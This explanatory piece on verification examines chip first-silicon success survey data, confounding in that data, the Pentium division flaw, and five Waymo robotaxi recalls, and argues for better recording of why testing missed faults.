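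The 2026 study also included questions about AI for the first time. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants use AI beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across their testing work. The main uses are finding the causes of bugs, writing tests and analysing coverage. Participants named integration with existing tools, poor data and lack of trust, rather than cost, as the main barriers.

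The definition of AI included older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8% is not a count of teams using language models. It also doesn't show how many teams use AI to steer random tests towards empty bins, or whether those teams see gains like those researchers measured with guided generators.

### How success can fall while the methods still work

The fall in first-silicon success from about 30% to 5% could have happened even with these methods in wide use and catching the same share of bugs as before, because one serious bug is enough to make a design fail. Suppose a design starts with 1,200 serious bugs and testing removes 99.9% of them. On average 1.2 are left, and if the bugs are independent, the chance that none is left is e^(−1.2), or about 30%. If a design starts with 3,000 serious bugs and testing removes the same share, 3 are left on average and the chance of success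 is e^(−3), or about 5%. Starting with 2.5 times as many bugs would therefore be enough to explain the whole fall.

The methods may also miss the kinds of fault that have become more common. Foster wrote in 2016 that constrained-random simulation generally works well on blocks and subsystems but doesn't scale to a whole chip. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* explains that a product can fail when hardware and software interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct and coverage is complete. For example, the software might switch a memory controller to low power while another block is still writing to it. Random tests that ran each block alone, without the software, would miss this.

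Andy Nightingale of the chip-design company Arteris describes the same pattern in Semiconductor Engineering's *Verification Fails To Keep Up*, a discussion among people from six companies. Customers test each block separately and all the tests pass, but a problem appears when they connect the blocks, perhaps because events happen in a different order.

Other respins have little to do with the logic that these methods test. In the 2020 study, 41% of respins involved problems with tuning analog circuits, which handle continuous signals instead of ones and zeros. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens, said in the same discussion that companies also make respins because a chip uses too much power or runs too slowly. Such a chip might have counted as a success when requirements were looser. He separately told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many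 as four respins, so a second version of their chips doesn't necessarily mean that testing went wrong.

### Explanations for the fall

Foster's main point in 2026 is that chips have fundamentally changed. Nearly all the designs in the study contain processors, which means that much more of their behaviour depends on software. In 2020, only 68% of custom chips had an embedded processor.

However, the 2026 study also included an especially large number of participants working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators. Such a sample would report more processors, and probably more respins, even if no type of chip had become harder to get right. For a changed mix alone to explain the fall since 2024, some type of chip would need a success rate of 5% or less. For example, if accelerators succeeded 2% of the time and everything else 20%, the share of accelerators would have to rise from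 31% to 83% in two years. That shift seems too large, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall. Comparing the same type of chip in both years would help separate the two explanations.

Siemens has also changed how it recruits participants. Until 2022 they came from industry lists, including members of Siemens' own training site, the Verification Academy, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. Since 2024 a sample provider has found participants and screened them for relevant experience. Siemens EDA says that the results are therefore no longer directly comparable with earlier ones, and that the change probably brought in more people responsible for whole systems. India's share of participants also fell, from 24% in 2020, according to Foster's slides on the *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, to 11% in 2024, according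 to Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*.

The change in recruitment could explain some or all of the drop from 24% to 14.4%. It can't explain the earlier drop from 32% to 24% or the latest one to 5%, because recruitment stayed the same across each of those. The timing of the change is somewhat uncertain, though, because Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* says the 2024 participants still came from industry lists.

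The survey's results can swing widely even when the recruitment method stays the same. The share of custom-chip projects following a safety standard fell from 59% in 2018 to 42% in 2020, a larger change than the latest drop in first-silicon success, though Foster suspected the 2018 figure was an anomaly. But three drops in a row in first-silicon success are harder to dismiss, and Schirrmeister said Synopsys's own survey shows the same trend, although its results are "not quite as bad".

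Schedule pressure is another possible cause. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that companies are making four or five times as many chips as before without hiring enough people to match. Understaffed teams may stop testing too early. But bugs can also make projects late, because a project that finds many of them takes longer to finish. The rise in late projects from 66% to 75% between 2022 and 2024 therefore doesn't establish whether schedule pressure caused the failures.

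In 2025 Foster partly blamed carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that had started designing their own chips and underestimated how much testing the chips need. He gave no separate success rate for these newcomers, and the post also recommended Siemens products.

A year later, he wrote that the data don't support a simple explanation such as a shortage of engineers, poor methods or schedule pressure, and that the study does not establish that any individual factor lowers first-silicon success. He was right, because too many things changed at once to isolate one cause. For the same reason, the study doesn't establish his own suggestion that a new kind of complexity caused the fall.

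### Why large chips succeeded more often than small ones

Survey data can easily mislead. In Siemens' *Conclusion* to the 2014 study, Foster reports that 34% of designs with more than 80 million gates had first-silicon success, compared with 27% of designs with fewer than 5 million. The difference was statistically significant, but it isn't evidence that adding gates prevents bugs.

The teams on small designs also had fewer testers per designer and used coverage and constrained-random simulation less. Because the groups differ in several ways at once, we can't tell which difference affected the result, a problem called *confounding*. Foster suggests that staffing and methods may explain the gap. Reuse may also matter, because many large-chip projects mostly assemble existing blocks, which may already have had years of testing. Foster gives this as one reason constrained-random simulation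 was less common on the largest designs.

Confounding can make a useful method look harmful. In the invented example below, a method raises the success rate for both simple and complex chips, but teams mostly use it on complex ones.

| Successful projects | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple chips | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Complex chips | 12 of 80 (15%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
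| All chips | 22 of 100 (22%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

A survey that reported only the bottom row would make random testing look harmful. The real survey could be misleading in the same way if engineers use more random testing on harder chips.

The survey's most direct evidence on whether the methods work comes from FPGA projects in 2020. Engineers can reprogram these chips, so instead of respins, respondents reported how many serious bugs had reached production. Only 17% of projects had none, and Foster's slides compare these with the rest.

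| Method | Used by projects with no escaped bugs | Used by projects with escaped bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained-random simulation | 37% | 32% |
| Functional coverage | 54% | 47% |
| Assertions (rules that the simulator checks during a run) | 47% | 39% |
| Code coverage | 62% | 52% |

By these figures, about 19% of the projects that used constrained-random simulation had no escaped bugs, compared with about 16% of those that didn't. All four methods were more common in the successful group. We would expect this if the methods work, but also if well-funded, experienced teams use more of every method and have fewer bugs for other reasons.

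The order of events is also unclear. The escaped bugs counted in the slides come from each participant's previous project. If the answers about methods describe the current project, some teams may have adopted a method because of those bugs. *ASIC/IC Verification Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*, Foster's Semiconductor Engineering article on the same study, says the data can't show whether teams used any particular method effectively. A team can answer yes whether it runs a few random tests on one block or millions on every block.

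Foster is more cautious when a result is unfavourable to a method. He concluded from the 2016 study that following a safety standard doesn't necessarily prevent bugs, but added that safety features make designs more complex and harder to test. This fair warning about confounding applies just as much to the favourable results for coverage and random testing.

A survey can show how many teams say they use a method and how often they report respins. If recruitment and the mix of participants stay similar, it can also show roughly how these figures change over time. Because teams choose methods to suit their chips, budgets and past failures, a survey can't establish whether a method works. Controlled experiments that count bugs, such as the swarm-testing comparison on C compilers, are better evidence of that.

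Companies could also learn more from their own respins by recording whether the generator, the coverage list or the checker was at fault for each bug that reached a manufactured chip.

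## Failures that reached users in a processor and a robotaxi fleet

Outsiders can sometimes work out why testing missed a fault once it has reached users and become public. The best-documented example in a chip is the division error in Intel's Pentium processor. Intel's own testing found the error in May 1994, after the chip had gone on sale but before a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, drew public attention to it (Shirriff, 2024, *Intel's $475 million error*).

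### One division in nine billion

The Pentium divided much as people do on paper, working out one digit of the answer at a time. At each step it used the first few bits of the divisor and of the remainder to look up the next digit in a table. Shirriff's analysis of the chip shows that 16 entries were missing from the table because of a mathematical mistake in its definition. Eleven of them made no difference, but when a division reached one of the other five, the chip read 0 instead of 2, and the rest of the answer was wrong.

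Few divisions reached those five entries. According to Microprocessor Report (1994), Intel put the share of number pairs that give a wrong answer at 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion, which matched the results of more than a trillion tests. A billion random divisions therefore had about an 11% chance of including an error. A checker that compared only the first three decimal digits would have passed every division, because the first 11 bits after the binary point were always correct.

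A finished Pentium continuously dividing random numbers would have made an error about every 75 minutes. Before manufacture, engineers have only a simulation of the chip, which runs far slower. If the simulation ran a million times slower than the chip, the average wait for an error would be more than 140 years.

### Divisors just below a boundary

Computers store a divisor as a binary number of the form 1.xxx multiplied by a power of two, and the power does not affect this error. Tim Coe and Peter Tang proved in 1995 that a division could go wrong only if the divisor's first four bits after the point were 0001, 0100, 0111, 1010 or 1101, and the next six bits were all ones.

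Such a divisor is less than 0.1% below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or below one of those numbers multiplied or divided by a power of two. Dividing by 2.999999 could therefore give a wrong result, depending on the number being divided, while dividing by 3 was safe. No whole number below 1,151 meets the condition, so a tester who divided only by whole numbers smaller than that would never have seen the error.

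The table used the divisor's first four bits after the binary point to choose a column. An engineer who knew this could have suspected trouble at the boundaries between columns and required the next six bits to be all ones, which puts the divisor just below a boundary. This constraint excludes 63 of every 64 random divisors but none that can trigger the error, so errors become 64 times as common, or about one in 137 million. A billion divisions would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one error. The engineer could have done this without knowing that any table entries were missing.

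Choosing both numbers near boundaries works far better. If both are one millionth less than a whole number below 100, about one division in 400 has an error of at least one part in a million. By the rule of three, 1,200 such tests would have had a 95% chance of exposing the flaw.

The mathematician Alan Edelman describes a division tester by William Kahan that concentrates its tests on and near such boundaries, so it is more likely than random testing to find this kind of flaw. He also describes a method by Randal Bryant that checks the whole table with binary decision diagrams, the graphs that some constraint solvers use to represent every legal test at once. Bryant's method confirms that the remainder stays within its limits at every step, so it doesn't depend on happening to draw a pair of numbers that triggers the error.

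Functional coverage could easily have missed the flaw. If the engineers had made one bin for each entry in the table, the missing entries would have had no bins, and the tests could have reached 100% coverage without checking them. The designers had left those entries out because they believed no division could reach them. A team makes the same mistake if it marks the combination "flooded and dry weather" as impossible.

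### Five recalls of a robotaxi fleet

Waymo's recalls are less well documented, but the official filings often describe what the cars did. Press reports differ on some dates and numbers. The first three rows of the table are based on filings with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and the last two on press accounts of filings made in November 2026.

| What went wrong | Filed | Vehicles | Known events | Remedy |
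|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove on past stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Software update, completed 17 November 2025 |
| Slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | One car described | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| Drove into freeway construction zones | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 described | Software update, completed 29 June 2026 |
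| Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 11, no collisions | In development |
| Mishandled hand signals from police and other emergency workers | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision described | Software update, completed 6 November 2026 |

The number of vehicles recalled is a poor measure of how common a failure is. All the cars in a recall run the affected software, so a single incident can lead to the recall of thousands of vehicles.

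### Deep water on a fast road

The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood incident of 20 April 2026 happened in San Antonio and that the water swept the empty car away.

The filing that NHTSA published describes the defect as occurring "on higher speed roadways". This suggests that the cars handled water better on slower roads, although this isn't stated directly in the filing. The dangerous case would then be a combination of standing water and a high speed limit.

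Separate bins for deep water and high speed limits can hide a lack of scenes with both. Suppose a team runs 10,000 simulated scenes, of which 100 have deep water and 2,000 have a speed limit of 40 mph or more. Both bins are covered many times over. If the generator chooses water and speed limit independently, about 20 scenes have both. But if all the flooded scenes are on slower side streets, none do, and only a cross, which has a bin for each combination, would reveal the gap. When Waymo presented its generative simulator in February 2026, one example was a flooded cul-de-sac. That scene would count towards a bin for floods, but probably not towards one for floods on fast roads.

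No public document seems to show which floods Waymo had simulated before April. The filing leaves the cause field blank and doesn't mention simulation. Waymo may never have simulated deep water on a fast road. It may instead have done so with a checker that accepted slowing down, or with simulated water that produced different sensor readings from real water. Engineers would fix the first problem with a new coverage bin, the second with a stricter checker and the third with a better simulator, so without knowing the cause, other companies can't learn much from the filing.

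The recall still lacked a final remedy in May, when NHTSA told Waymo to describe one in an amended report.

### The school-bus recall and what followed

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why Waymo's cars sometimes didn't stay stopped. Their software had long included features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

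The update created this fault, so the fleet's miles on earlier software could not have revealed it. One defence is to run the old and new versions through the same scenes and look for those where only the new one fails, as the developers of adaptive stress testing did for aircraft. The runs would also have to continue after the car stopped for the bus, because the mistake came afterwards and a test that ended at the stop would have passed.

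Waymo's fleet monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. The company identified the cause in October and updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

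The district's count had reached 19 by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025). It had reached 23 by the time the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opened its inquiry on 23 January 2026 (Education Week, 2026).

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January in which a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

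Tests of the driving software would have missed this failure unless they included remote workers who sometimes gave wrong answers. The tests should have covered the car and its remote support together. The incident doesn't show that the November update failed to correct the original fault.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the remedy had been adequate (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

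The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty behaviour had lasted about eight weeks before Waymo finished updating the cars, and nearly 51 weeks passed between then and the query. If, for example, 40 incidents had happened in the first period and 60 in the second, the weekly number would have fallen by about three quarters. If the fleet was also growing, the number per mile would have fallen further. But the cars kept passing school buses after Waymo had reported the problem as fixed.

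The counts also depend on how violations are detected. Austin's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing them, so the district could document violations that would probably have gone unnoticed elsewhere. A large share of the known incidents may come from Austin for this reason alone.

### Three ways into a closed freeway

The freeway recalls involved several scenarios that an engineer might put in a single "construction zone" bin. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) starts with six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking the closure and entered lanes under construction. In the Bay Area events, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise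 the construction zone, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June with software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the cars when it detected a possible one.

In the third group of events, the three cars that prompted California's freeway ban entered a closed section of US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a separate incident in which a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in other states too.

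Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles and eleven closed-lane events, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, notes a report of 3,871 vehicles, which may be a mix-up with the June recall, where the number was 3,871.

These events are not independent trials. The 13 in the June filing happened on only three dates. Since the cars run the same software, if one fails at a closure, the next is likely to fail there too. If all seven Bay Area cars met the same row of cones, their failures provide about as much information as one failure. Similarly, a hundred cars passing one well-marked closure are weak evidence about other closures.

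The remaining recall, for hand signals, involved an even more specific combination of events. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision occurred. A test that kept the officer in full view would not have reproduced the failure.

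In the school-bus and Bay Area cases, one sensible rule in the software overrode another. The rule against holding up priority vehicles overrode the rule to stay behind the bus, and the rule to avoid freeway hazards overrode the rule to stay outside the cones. Engineers usually build crosses from road conditions, but they could also build them from the software's rules, with one bin for each pair of rules that can require different actions. Thirty rules make only 435 pairs, although creating a scene for each may take some ingenuity.

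### Recalls and a low crash rate

Besides the 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes on surface streets, Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Rivers. *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports the company's December 2025 statement that its cars had a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are Waymo's own comparisons, and the size of each reduction depends on which human drivers it chose to compare with.

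The recalls are consistent with these figures. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the fleet's mileage, two of them in closed lanes, and the fleet had 180, ten of them in closed lanes. The fleet would have had 82% fewer injury crashes overall but five times as many in closed lanes. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi would care mostly about the overall figure, while a road worker would care mostly about the figure for closed lanes.

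Even if all eleven closed-lane events in November's recall had injured someone, the total in this example would have risen only from 180 to 191, and the reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%.

Rare events matter more for deaths than for injuries. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. A single crash that killed three road workers would match that total. The national rate is only a rough guide, because it includes many roads where the fleet doesn't drive. But a low rate of ordinary injuries provides little reassurance about crashes that could kill several people at once.

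Human behaviour is also a questionable standard for judging some of these failures. In the Austin incident on 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same school bus. A fleet could easily do better than that and still endanger children. Unlike human drivers, though, thousands of cars can be corrected with one update, provided the company has understood the cause.

### Counting the failures that testing prevented

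Recalls include only the faults that reached users, so they can't show how well simulation works for rare events. Suppose one company starts with 1,000 dangerous faults and finds 990 of them in simulation, and another starts with 12 and finds two. Each releases cars with ten faults and may eventually file ten recalls, even though the first company's simulation caught 99% of its faults and the second's caught 17%.

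The number of recalls also depends on how carefully a company monitors its fleet and how readily it files them. Waymo found the first school-bus event through its monitoring, as the event had not led to a citation. A company that didn't look for such events would not have known to report it.

A case report can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it happens. To estimate how often it happens, investigators also need to know how many times the situation arose. Nineteen violations would be a rate of about 1 in 10 if Waymo's cars had met 200 stopped school buses in Austin, but about 1 in 10,000 if they had met 200,000. The filings don't give the number of encounters with stopped school buses, floods or closed lanes.

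Companies could make these cases much more informative without revealing their software. Engineers can review their earlier tests, as with chip respins, and record whether the generator, the checker or the simulator was at fault. If recall filings had to include that finding and the number of similar faults that simulation had caught before release, regulators could begin to judge how well a company's testing works.
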